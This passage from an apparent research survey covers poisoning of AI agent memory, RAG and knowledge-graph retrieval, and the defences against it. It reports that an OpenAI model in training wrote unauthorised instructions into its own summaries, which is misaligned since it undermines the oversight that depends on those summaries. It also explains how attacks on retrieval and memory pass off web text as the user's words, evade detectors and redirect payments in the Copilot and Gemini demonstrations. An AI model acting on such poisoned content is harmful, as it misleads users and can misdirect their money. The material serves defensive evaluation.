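| 0.15 (recommended) | 77% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 56% | 0% |

A simpler version required each claim to match a user turn word for word. It caught nearly every false attribution but also demoted 72% to 100% of the legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. Telling the model in the summary prompt to ignore injected text stopped only about 13% of the false attributions with Claude and 25% with GPT.

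The 2% is about six of the 324 claims in four clean sessions. Dabirsiaghi expects that an attacker who imitates the user's wording would often evade the check, but did not test this.

The check could also miss small factual changes. If the user mentioned 20 playlists and a web page mentions 15, a summary with the number 15 resembles both sources. The check might match the summary to the user's remark and leave the false number in place. To catch the error, it would have to compare names and numbers exactly while still allowing paraphrase elsewhere.

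Fei and colleagues' system preserves the user's messages instead of judging the summary. It adds a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and carries the message through compaction unchanged. The agent continues from the summary, but the component that grants permissions reads only the tagged messages. The software first checks that no message is missing, altered or out of order, and permits no actions if one is. In 40 attacked sessions where the agent read the summary as a user message, the attacker's action succeeded 7 times without this protection and never with it. The agent also completed 13 of the users' tasks with the protection, compared with 9 without it.

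In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex, which has a reviewer model that judges whether the user authorised an action. The software now tells the reviewer that the assistant wrote the summary. Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries to mention a pending payment that the user had never requested. The reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments before the change and none of 33 after it.

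Unauthorised text can enter a summary without an outside attacker. Fei and colleagues cite *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries* (September 2026), in which OpenAI disclosed that a model in training had written unauthorised instructions into its own summaries.

### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

These protections deal with claims attributed to the user. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, asks more generally what a system can rely on when an attacker can get a memory rewritten. Let $D(x)$ be the authority that a defence gives to a memory $x$, meaning how far the agent may act on it. Louck calls the defence malleable if, for some memory, there is a series of changes $\tau$ such that

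$$D(\tau(x))>D(x)$$

without the consent of the user or another trusted party. The theory covers three kinds of change.

| Change | Example | Defence based on content | Defence based on derivation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent summarises the text | The agent rewrites a web page's claim as its own note | Fails | Fails if the rewriting breaks the recorded link |
| A trusted tool repeats the text | A notes app returns a passage that someone copied from the page | Fails | Fails, because the latest link leads to a trusted tool |
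| The attacker creates false agreement | Several planted records make the same claim | Fails | Holds, because each record still has its link |

Louck instead proposes recording each item's origin when it arrives and giving anything derived from several items the lowest trust level among them. A summary of a web page then has no more authority than the page, however the model words it. An agent may still act on such information if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user approves that specific action.

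Louck wrote a small formal model of this process and used a program called TLC to check every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. For defences based on content or on links that rewriting can break, TLC found that the system could store an untrusted item, paraphrase it and then take an unauthorised action based on it. Removing the record of origin also led to a violation. With Louck's rules, TLC found no violations in the 3,270 reachable states.

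This proves the result for the small model. To extend it, Louck used TLC to check that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one, then argued by hand that the reasoning does not depend on the number of slots or sessions. The general result, for memories of arbitrary size, has no complete machine-checked proof.

The proof also assumes that the system labels every origin correctly. The software has to identify the channel reliably, and the attacker must not be able to forge labels or control the user's approvals. The system also has to know which memory supplied the value in a proposed action. In some experiments, Louck estimated this by matching text, but an attacker could evade the matching by disguising the value.

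Derivation records can still be useful despite this result. They are weak when they rely on a link that a rewrite can remove or that stops at the last trusted tool. A history that always leads back to the first source and that no rewrite can change would satisfy Louck's conditions.

In tests with eight models, attacks that used the three kinds of change succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 68% with content-based trust scores, 47% with derivation history and 0% with Louck's rules. These figures are weak evidence about particular rival products, because Louck represented each type of defence with a simple rule. The content rule accepted any memory that looked harmless, so it was almost certain to fail once an attack had been reworded.

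Another test used a language model to score each memory for signs of malice. At a setting that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of attacks got through. A stricter setting reduced this to 3.7% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. The test included only 27 legitimate cases, but these results would be expected if rewriting had made harmful and harmless memories look alike.

### The provenance firewall

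Xu and colleagues' system, published in July 2026, applies a similar rule to each claim within a memory. They call it the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. The platform records the source, the level of trust and any confirmation by the user, and the model that writes the memory cannot edit these fields. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If sources $o_1,\dots,o_n$ support a claim $q$, its authority is limited by the least trusted of them:

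$$\text{auth}(q)\le\min_i\,\text{auth}(o_i)$$

Suppose a user says they want to buy a music subscription, a web page supplies the seller's payment address, and the memory writer combines the two in one sentence. The wish to buy has the authority of the user's history, but the address has only the authority of an external source. When the agent proposes a payment to that address, the firewall finds the claim the address came from. Payments require information the user has confirmed, so the firewall blocks this one until the user confirms the address.

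The experiments also show why the labels must exist before the model writes a summary. One version let the model summarise without source records, then filtered the summaries by looking for clues to their origin. In all four settings tested, attacks succeeded exactly as often as without the filter. Another version asked a model to work out each memory's source from its text. With a strict prompt, this version blocked every harmless action, and with a permissive one it let 98% of attacks through.

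Source notes in the memory's text were not enough either. In two settings where the memory writer included them but nothing enforced them, 97% and 100% of attacks succeeded, with the agent acting on the claim even though it had the source information.

With complete and correct metadata, no unauthorised high-risk action passed the firewall in any test, and actions the user had confirmed still worked. The rule largely guarantees this result, so the tests with damaged metadata are more informative. When 20% of the source records were missing, the firewall still blocked every attack, but only 81% of the harmless actions succeeded. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 9% of attacks succeeded, and when they lowered the risk level of 10% of actions, 11% did.

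Neither the firewall nor Louck's system would stop the assistant from giving the wrong playlist count, because the firewall lets external information support read-only actions and Louck's rules cover consequential actions but not answers. However, both preserve the count's origin, so the assistant could tell the user that a web page gives the number as 15. That would be more accurate than presenting the number as the user's own record.

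### Summaries of a knowledge graph

Some retrieval systems write summaries before anyone asks a question. GraphRAG, a form of RAG built on a knowledge graph, splits a collection into short passages and has a model extract the people, places and things in each, and the relations between them. It merges the results into one graph, divides the graph into clusters of closely connected items, and has a model summarise each cluster. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant summaries, and the model answers from those instead of the original passages.

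A false relation can therefore affect many answers. If a planted passage links a company's payroll system to the wrong server, the cluster summary may repeat the link. Questions about where payroll runs, what to back up and whom to call during a failure could then all get wrong answers. The GRAGPOISON attack adds text that creates or strengthens such relations. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later showed that an attacker can also do this by editing existing text.

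The targeted attack looks for a cluster in which the subject of a question has many connections and the summary is short, so that a small change has a large effect. A model then rewrites a few passages about that subject. On one text of 94,496 words, the attack produced the intended wrong answer for 93% of questions. The smallest successful change was 48 words, and the average was 155.

The second attack is meant to make the whole graph less reliable. It changes pronouns and other references so that the system no longer recognises two mentions as the same person or thing. Changing 60 of 134,072 words reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. Each document had only 20 to 30 test questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

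Detectors that read the passages found very few of the changes.

| Detector | Targeted edits found | Reference edits found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6% | 4% | 5–8% |
| Language model | 12% | 10% | 12–14% |

A language model had written these edits to read smoothly, so a perplexity filter had little to detect. Each changed reference was also harmless on its own, and the changes had an effect only when the system tried to connect passages from different parts of the document.

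Comparing the graph before and after an edit looks more promising. For an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, the graph had 379 relations before the reference attack and 390 after it, so counting relations would not have exposed the attack. But only 28% of the original relations remained. This could be a strong warning sign, although Wen and colleagues do not report how much the graph changes when a model rebuilds it from unedited text. A defender would have to measure that normal variation before relying on this sign.

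A record of edits to the source documents would be easier to interpret, since it would show which 60 words had changed and who changed them. An investigator can use that record to trace an answer that looks wrong only if the system keeps links from each summary to its relations and from each relation to its source passages. Without those links, the investigator can correct the summary but may leave the altered passage in place, and the error will return the next time the system builds the graph.

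### Spread between agents

A shared store lets one agent's summary become another agent's source. Suppose the browsing agent saves "User has 15 playlists" from a web page, and a second agent includes this in a weekly report. A third agent then searches the store and finds two matching records. Both come from the same page, but a system that counts records will treat them as independent evidence. No one has to plant the second copy, because the agents produce it in their ordinary work.

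Louck's rules address this by counting two trusted sources as independent only if they have different verified identities, different administrators and no common source of data. Louck tested a case in which an attacker controlled two trusted sources that shared an origin. A simple count let 67% of attacks through, while a check that recognised the common origin stopped them all. When the two sources were independent, both methods let 67% through. The check also needs a record of where each source gets its data, which a shared store often lacks.

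The origin can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. When a Claude Code agent delegates a task, the new agent receives its instructions as a user message. Claude Code also loads a project's instruction file as a user message at the start of a session, and an agent may be able to edit that file. In both cases, text from a web page can reach the next agent as if the user had written it.

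Labels stored in a shared file need protection for the same reason. An agent that can edit a source field can forge it as easily as it can write a false claim. Fei and colleagues tested a filter that accepted any record marked as a user message, except those marked as summaries. The filter worked within a single program. When an attacker copied old records into a file the agent could write to, the filter accepted them, but the system with cryptographic tags rejected them.

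A system can also treat everything written by other agents as untrusted, as Karunanidhi's software does, but trust-weighted ranking may then hide their honest findings too. Keeping the original source with each claim would be more precise. The third agent would find two records with the same web address and could count them as one external source.

The loss of origin in memory shared between agents has had little testing. Louck leaves shared memory out of scope, and Xu and colleagues did not test stores shared by several users or the transfer of authority between agents. Their rules could extend to shared stores, but every agent that writes to the store would have to pass on the original labels. A single agent that saved its summaries without those labels would give the summarized claims a new origin.

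## How far published detection rates can be trusted

A detection rate depends on the poisoned texts in the test as well as on the detector. If all the poisoned texts share an accidental feature, a detector can score well by recognising that feature, and an attacker can then defeat it by leaving the feature out. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, looked for such features in 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. In 8 of them, the poison verifiably contained the target question word for word, because the released code for PoisonedRAG puts the question in front of every false passage. In 5 others, the poison was unusual in length or contained repeated text. In 2, it had none of these features, and the published material for the remaining 6 did not show how the poison was made.

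The survey includes several detectors from earlier sections.

| Detector | Poison in its tests | False-positive rate at the threshold used |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Target question copied in front, according to its released code | Not reported |
| ReliabilityRAG | False text repeated 3 to 10 times | Not reported |
| AV Filter | False text repeated twice | Reported |
| D-SCAN | 119 to 162 words long, against exactly 100 for clean passages | Not reported |
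| RevPRAG | Unclear | Reported |

Word count alone would have separated D-SCAN's poisoned and clean passages with an AUROC of 0.999. The test therefore could not rule out that D-SCAN relied on length, though this doesn't prove that it did. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

### Two measurements of the poison

Kumar and Sahaym propose two statistics that anyone can compute before running a detector. Containment is the share of poisoned texts that include the whole target question as an unbroken string, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of poisoned texts whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean texts. If an attacker plants four texts for the playlists question and three repeat it exactly, containment is 0.75. If those percentiles are 12 and 60 words and only one of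 the four texts falls in that range, length overlap is 0.25.

The researchers tested how well poisoned text can be detected from the copied question alone or from short length alone. They built two deliberately crude detectors, one for each feature, and ran both on PoisonedRAG-style poison in four collections.

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap | Poison missed by the question check (clean passages flagged) | Poison missed by the length check |
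|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% (2.5%) | 100% |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% (0.5%) | 0% |
| Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.9% (29.8%) | 100% |
| Legal contracts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7.7% (2.9%) | 99.2% |

On Natural Questions, the question check outperformed every published defence in the comparison. A near-perfect score on the medical collection is even weaker evidence that a defence works, since both crude detectors get one too. The legal result looks odd because every clean contract passage has exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length falls outside the clean range. Much of the poison there was not especially short.

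### Deleting the copied question

The main experiment tested RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues, on the false passages that Zou and colleagues released, with and without the question placed before each passage. (Kumar and colleagues built a different, leave-one-out filter with the same name.) RAGuard compares how well a language model predicts different parts of a passage, and checks whether the passage is unusually similar to the query. It flags passages whose scores are extreme compared with those of clean passages.

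Deleting the question from the false passages lowered RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised its miss rate from 0.191 to 0.763, while its false-positive rate stayed near 6%. The edit did little to hinder the attack, because 93% of the shortened passages still reached the top ten. However, that collection had only about 24,000 documents. When Zou and colleagues tested the full collection of 2.7 million, leaving out the question halved the share of retrieved passages that were false.

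Leaving out the copied question barely affected TrustRAG's first stage, which removes tight clusters of similar passages. Given five clean and five poisoned passages per question, its released code removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the copied question and 98.0% without it. This stage relies on a different feature of PoisonedRAG, which plants five similar passages for each question.

Even the 99.6% figure makes TrustRAG look better than it is. When the researchers gave the same code only the top five search results, as TrustRAG's own software does, all five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG then deleted every result for 84 questions, leaving the model with no text to answer from.

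### A wrong threshold or no signal

The medical poison was much shorter than the clean abstracts, so Kumar and Sahaym padded it to a normal length with sentences from clean abstracts whose words they had shuffled. After padding, TrustRAG's first stage missed 82.7% of the poison, up from none. A detector the researchers had trained themselves missed 98.6%, also up from none, although its AUROC was still 0.953.

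A high AUROC and a useless detector are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. These invented scores show two ways to fail at a threshold of 0.5:

| Poison in the test | Scores of poisoned passages | Scores of clean passages | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Padded | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |
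| Padded, without the question | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 |

In the middle row, the detector still ranks every poisoned passage above every clean one, so lowering the threshold to 0.1 would fix the problem. In the bottom row, the scores don't distinguish poisoned passages from clean ones, so no threshold would help.

With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of clean passages, the trained detector missed 32.1% of the padded poison instead of 98.6%, but that threshold was set using the test data. A threshold set in advance from other clean passages helped much less. In a version of the test with ordinary clean sentences as filler, it cut the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and flagged about 1.5 percentage points more clean passages. When the researchers removed both the copied question and the difference in length, AUROC fell to 0.503, but only 18% of the poison was still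 retrieved.

The trained detector used short length as a sign of poisoning, which made the original test easier but the detector worse at catching poisoned passages that had been padded. When the researchers retrained it without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6% of the padded poison.

Detection rates also depend on the filler used to pad the poisoned passages. When the filler was ordinary clean sentences, a perplexity filter missed 36% of the poison and RAGuard missed 52%, but both caught all of it when the filler was shuffled words. Fluent filler makes the whole passage look more predictable, so these two detectors missed the poison because of the filler's content. An earlier draft of the paper attributed the misses to length, but the researchers withdrew that claim after this test.

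### Limits of the critique

The evidence covers four collections, with 40 test questions each, and one embedding model. In three collections, the researchers generated the poison themselves from published templates. The two statistics indicate which collections are too easy, but they don't predict how a given detector will respond. The direction they predicted was wrong in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and detector.

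The RAGuard figures come from the researchers' own version of the software, which may contain errors. An earlier draft included a distance-based detector called DRS, closely related to the one Xian and colleagues tested. The researchers had fitted it to 199 clean documents, too few for embeddings of 384 numbers, and it flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages. After they corrected this, it flagged 3.5% of them but missed 70% of the poison. They ran the released code only for TrustRAG and one other defence, RAGDefender.

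Kumar and Sahaym's own detector can also be evaded. An attacker who could query it repeatedly, and who reworded each passage until it was accepted, got 97.7% of the poisoned passages past it, so Kumar and Sahaym don't present it as a defence. The case against the benchmarks doesn't depend on the detector, because the question-deletion test changed only the attackers' own text.

### When poison is rare

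Even an accurate detection rate can mislead an operator whose collection contains far less poison than the test did. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that are poisoned, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

In a collection of 10,000 items, 10 of them poisoned, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would raise on average 9.5 true alerts and 499.5 false ones (0.05 × 9,990). Its precision would be about 1.9%, so a reviewer would check about 54 flagged items for each poisoned one found. On a test set that is half poisoned, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

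Half the alerts would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.1%. Few of the tests in earlier sections had enough clean items to show a rate that low. By a common statistical rule, finding no false alarms among $n$ clean items shows only that the true rate is probably below $3/n$. That limit is 3% for 100 items, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Screening only the passages a search returns still produces false alarms. If each search returns ten passages and the detector has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each, then $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of clean searches lose at least one passage. Nearly all searches are clean when an attacker targets only a few questions, so the 40% rate applies to nearly all of them. The losses matter most when only one record holds the answer, as with the playlist count.

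### What a fall in attack success can hide

Many papers on defences report attack success rate, the share of target questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer. A system that always replied "I don't know" would score zero, the best possible result. Karunanidhi's accuracy figures don't have this weakness, because an abstention counts against the system.

*Prevented is Not Protected* compares four answers to each question, produced with clean or poisoned passages and with or without the defence. $P$ is the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and $J$ is the share on which the model gives that answer only when defended. The real improvement is $N=P-J$.

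With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 questions but introduced it on 20 others. The system therefore gave the attacker's answer on 60 questions both with and without the defence. A report that counted only prevented attacks would have listed 20 successes.

This count used string matching, which treats any mention of the attacker's answer as a success. The researchers read all 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. They then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table shows how many of 100 attacks, each with one planted passage, counted as successful under each scoring method.

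| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, judged | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG, adapted | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Prompt urging caution | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

TrustRAG appears useless or effective on HotpotQA depending on the scoring method. The scoring method can also reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, a defence called KeywordAgg, which answers from each passage separately and combines the keywords, did slightly better than TrustRAG by string match (42 against 46, where lower is better) but much worse by judgement (20 against 7). Telling the model to be careful made matters worse by both methods.

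The judged figures still don't show that TrustRAG's answers were useful. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not grade 147 of the answers given with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without a defence. Of the answers it could grade, it marked 29 of 53 correct with TrustRAG and 87 of 120 without. Its verdicts were also unreliable, matching those of human reviewers on only 50 of 98 answers. The researchers leave open whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of answers to harmless questions, which seems right on this evidence.

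Correcting poisoned results by subtracting the clean ones can make a defense look better when it has made the clean results worse. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG reduced the apparent effect of poisoning by 12 points, but only because the attacker's answer became 12 points more common in clean searches.

The number of planted passages can matter as much as the scoring. Two simple detectors in the same study, which look at the gaps and the spread in retrieval scores, each stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage per question. With five per question, neither stopped any of the 96 successful attacks. Presumably a single planted passage stands out from the others retrieved with it, but five leave no others to compare them with. Detectors that look for clusters are instead weak against single passages, so testing with only one number of planted passages can make either kind look good.

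### Layers with the same blind spot

Developers often combine checks, hoping one will catch what another misses. If three checks each missed 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would pass all three. If all three relied on the same feature and so missed the same attacks, one in ten would pass.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a defence with three layers and then reported how it failed. The first examines each document for repetitive wording, stock phrases and a copied question. The second ranks the remaining documents by a trust score:

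$$\text{trust}=0.45\,p+0.35\,c+0.20\,r$$

Here $p$ is a score for the source, $c$ measures how much wording the document shares with the other retrieved documents, and $r$ is its relevance to the query. In the third layer, three models from different companies answer from the same documents and vote. If fewer than two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents and queries the models again.

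The researchers tested this on the full Natural Questions collection with Zou and colleagues' poison, then repeated the test without the copied question.

| Attack | Collection | Success without a defence | Success with all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the copied question | Natural Questions | 79% | 1% |
| With the copied question | HotpotQA | 89% | 10% |
| Without it | Natural Questions | 56% | 62% |
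| Without it | HotpotQA | 86% | 85% |

Copying the question into a document gave it a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, which was the threshold for blocking it. This rule accounted for nearly all the protection. Without the question, all 500 poisoned documents passed the first layer, and the other two layers gave no protection. Leaving out the question makes the attack 23 points less successful against an undefended system on Natural Questions, so tests of undefended systems would not show that omitting it works better against this defense.

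The other layers failed together because both depend on the retrieved documents as a group. Suppose several false documents share much of their wording, and one of them has $c=0.9$ and $r=0.9$, while a genuine document has $c=0.4$ and $r=0.6$. In the experiment, the software marked every planted document as poisoned, which set its $p$ to 0.1, while ordinary documents got 0.5. The false document's trust is then 0.54, higher than the genuine one's 0.485, even though the false document carries a label that no real system would have. If the three models disagree, the system discards the genuine document and queries them again.

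Mohanty and colleagues found that shared wording began to favour false documents when these made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. They had expected this to happen only once false documents were a majority. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one false document among five, and 42% of the time with two.

Models from different companies still made correlated errors. When all five documents were false, the average agreement score was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. When none were false, the system sometimes treated the models' different phrasings of the same fact as disagreement, and it discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions.

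### Measuring across sessions

Tests on document collections usually end after one answer, but a poisoned memory can affect an agent weeks later. *MemoryDojo* runs agents through 155 series of tasks, using five memory systems and starting a new session for each task. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool result. The table covers series of similar tasks, with attack text the researchers optimised for each memory system.

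| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the session where the text appeared | Later sessions in which memory returned the poison | Series with a successful attack in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 93% | 71% |
| Memora | 25% | 93% | 67% |
| Letta | 26% | 72% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 72% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 31% | 30% |

A test that stopped after the first session would make Graphiti look nearly safe, with a 4% attack success rate, though the attack later succeeded in 30% of its series. Measuring storage instead would overstate the risk, because Graphiti stored some form of the poison every time but returned it in fewer than a third of later sessions.

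The memory's existing contents also affect the result. When the researchers started each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed different kinds of tasks, the attack never succeeded in a later session with Letta, but it did in 45% of Memora's series. An experiment that starts with an empty memory may therefore be weak evidence about an assistant that someone has used for months.

Poison can also spread within a memory, because an agent that acts on a poisoned record may save a new record of what it did. In 63% of the later sessions in which A-MEM returned poison, at least one of the poisoned records was either a new record of this kind or an older record that had been rewritten. A detector that finds and deletes the original record could therefore score perfectly when records are written and still leave the attack working.

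*MemoryDojo* tests no defences, and its attacks contain instructions, so it provides no detection rate for false facts. But its measures would suit a test of defences against false facts. They include the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and, in the series with earlier conversations, whether the agent can still answer a question about those conversations. Poisoning reduced this recall in three of the five systems.

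### What a credible evaluation must report

Kumar and Sahaym propose reporting rules for filters that screen search results. The table combines them with the measurements that the other three studies call for. An evaluation of a detector for the playlist assistant would need to include:

| Report | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| How the poison was made | Containment and length overlap for the text the attack actually inserts, and the number of planted items per question |
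| Tests that remove one feature at a time | At least two, including those that change nothing, and meaningless filler when changing length |
| Errors at the threshold used | Miss rate and false-positive rate, the number of clean items behind them, and the expected number of alerts at a realistic share of poison |
| Whether an edited attack still works | The share of edited texts that the search still returns with the false claim intact |
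| Results for an attacker who knows the defence | Attack success with the whole system running, and what each layer blocked |
| The answers | Correct answers, attacker's answers, other errors and abstentions, with and without poison and with and without the defence |
| Later sessions | Whether poison returns or spreads, and whether the agent still remembers harmless facts |

Some published tests already provide part of this information. Jiao and colleagues, for instance, report how many legitimate passages GuardRAG deletes and how it performs against attackers who adapt to it.

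The clean items also need to include hard cases. A detector tested on the false claim of 15 playlists should also be tested on a true correction from a user who deleted five playlists and said so. A low false-positive rate on easy records, such as those about chamomile tea, doesn't show how often the detector would reject that user's correction.

Detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate, since one that blocks most of the collection will also miss very little poison. Researchers could make this easier by publishing each item's score. Operators could then work out the errors at a threshold that suits them, using the share of poison they expect in their own records.

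## Why an attack looks like an ordinary model error

Researchers who test a detector know which records are poisoned, but an operator usually starts with a complaint about a wrong answer and has to find the cause. Models, searches and summarisers also fail without an attack, often in the same ways. The table gives four examples for the playlist assistant, whose user has 20 playlists.

| What the operator sees | How an attack could cause it | How an ordinary fault could cause it |
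|---|---|---|
| The assistant says 15, a number the user never mentioned | It repeats a planted record | The model invents the number, which developers call a hallucination |
| The search fails to return the true record | Planted records worded like the question take the top places | Other records about playlists rank higher |
| The assistant gives an old total that the user has corrected | A planted record presents the old total as the latest | The memory system never replaced the old record |
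| The assistant states a guess as a fact | A summary repeats a web page's claim without its source | A summary leaves out the user's "I think" |

The wrong answer can be the same, word for word, whichever cause produced it.

### Memory errors without an attacker

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a memory system into summarising, storing and retrieving, and tests for faults in each. In its example of a summary fault, "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". In a storage fault, the system keeps "Dan likes pizza" after the user says Dan now hates it. In a retrieval fault, the search misses a relevant memory or returns one that is similar but doesn't apply. These faults match the last three rows of the table.

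The four memory systems tested had different weaknesses. StructMem, which stores a graph of linked facts, did well on cause and effect but poorly at returning several compatible preferences, such as three kinds of hat for one trip. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. A missing preference is therefore weaker evidence of tampering in StructMem than in Mem0, and an operator has to know which errors a system usually makes before treating an error as suspicious.

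In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced wrong answers on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations spread over many sessions, to the first stage that failed. When the conversation contained the right answer, 63.8% of errors began at retrieval. When it contained no answer and the system should have said so, 97.7% of errors began with the system writing a memory that was unsupported or too general.

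Poisoning also produces both patterns. A planted record can push a true one out of the results, or supply an answer to a question that the real conversation leaves open. Ha and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores this as a general fact that ibuprofen works for headaches, without the warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. If the user has asthma, someone who found that record might well suspect an attack.

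Repeated rewriting can also damage a memory built entirely from correct information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI that GPT-5.4 could already solve without a memory. They had the model build up notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising the notes after each solution. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the repeated revision.

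Newer models that managed their own memories improved at first and then declined, even with no attacker present. GPT-5.5 fell from a peak of 80% to 68% after 400 steps, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48%. An operator might mistake this kind of decline for a sign of tampering.

One cause was that the models removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Suppose an agent learns to open urgent emails first when they come from the user's manager, and a later revision drops the part about the manager. The remaining rule, to always prioritise urgent-looking emails, is the one A-MemGuard uses as its example of a harmful record.

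*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often ordinary processing drops a caveat. The original notes recorded an agent's claim that an action was authorised and marked the claim as unverified. Five summarisers lost the caveat in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs, or 17% if weakened caveats also count. Five memory compressors, models that shorten a text into a note for storage, lost it in 36% to 90% of cases. One output was an order to reset the chief executive's password and send out the new one, "as per authorization".

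Hu then passed notes about 40 risky actions through a summariser and a compressor, and asked another model whether to approve each action. Three models tried in this role approved at most 5% of the actions when they saw the original marker, and 57% to 81% when they saw the processed note. With a better summariser, some wording about the claim's status survived 98% of the time, but the models still approved 43% to 48% of the actions, so a caveat can evidently remain in a note yet be too weak to prevent approval. All the models in this chain had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

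An attacker who wants a web page's claim to be mistaken for the user's own statement relies on the same loss. A missing caveat therefore shows that the rewriting went wrong, but not that anyone intended it.

### Raising the hallucination rate on purpose

Most of the attacks described so far aim for a particular false answer, which gives an investigator something to search for. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested an attack with no such target. The attack counted as successful if the model's response left out the correct answer and an automatic detector classed the response as a hallucination.

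The test used questions from RAGTruth, a dataset for studying hallucination. The attack raised the hallucination rate from 6% to 98% with Qwen3 8B and from 2% to 95% with Llama 3 8B. In one example, a user asked how to fold a quilt and got an irrelevant reply instead of the usual instructions. The same automatic detector measured the rates with and without the attack, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the increase.

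A user who got such a reply would probably think the model had failed. The reply doesn't obviously benefit anyone, and a test that counts how often a system gives the attacker's chosen answer would record nothing, because the attacker didn't choose one.

An attack sharply raises the error rate only for the questions the attacker chose. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions a day and hallucinates on 2% of them, and an attacker targets questions that come up a total of ten times a day. If the hallucination rate for those ten rises to 95%, the overall rate rises from 2% to about 2.1%. An operator who tracks only the overall rate would mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

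The same method can slant answers to controversial questions. With Qwen3 8B, the share of answers with a negative tone rose from 6% to 60%. A user could easily attribute that slant to the model's training.

An ordinary hallucination often has no support in the retrieved text, whereas a poisoned answer may follow that text closely. An operator can use this difference to tell them apart only if the system has saved the retrieved text.

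### Cases in deployed products

Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes an August 2024 demonstration on Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's files and emails. In the scenario, an employee shares a file with a colleague. The file falsely states that one of Zenity's engineers will be the next chief executive of Microsoft, but it contains no commands for Copilot. The colleague never opens the file, but Copilot indexes it and repeats the claim when the colleague asks who the next chief executive will be.

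Without more information, the colleague could reasonably call this a hallucination. But Copilot also displayed the source file, which listed the employee as its author, and Zenity Labs acknowledges that this could raise questions.

Another Zenity demonstration that month removed this clue. According to PromptRiskDB's *Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider*, the researchers sent an email with false bank details for a user who needed to make a transfer. The email also contained a prompt injection, which changed the document reference in Copilot's answer. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) reports that Zenity's presentation at the Black Hat security conference also used indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek describes a demonstration on Google's Gemini in which an injection made the assistant give the attacker's bank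 account when the user asked for a customer's. A user could mistake either banking error for a search that returned the wrong record.

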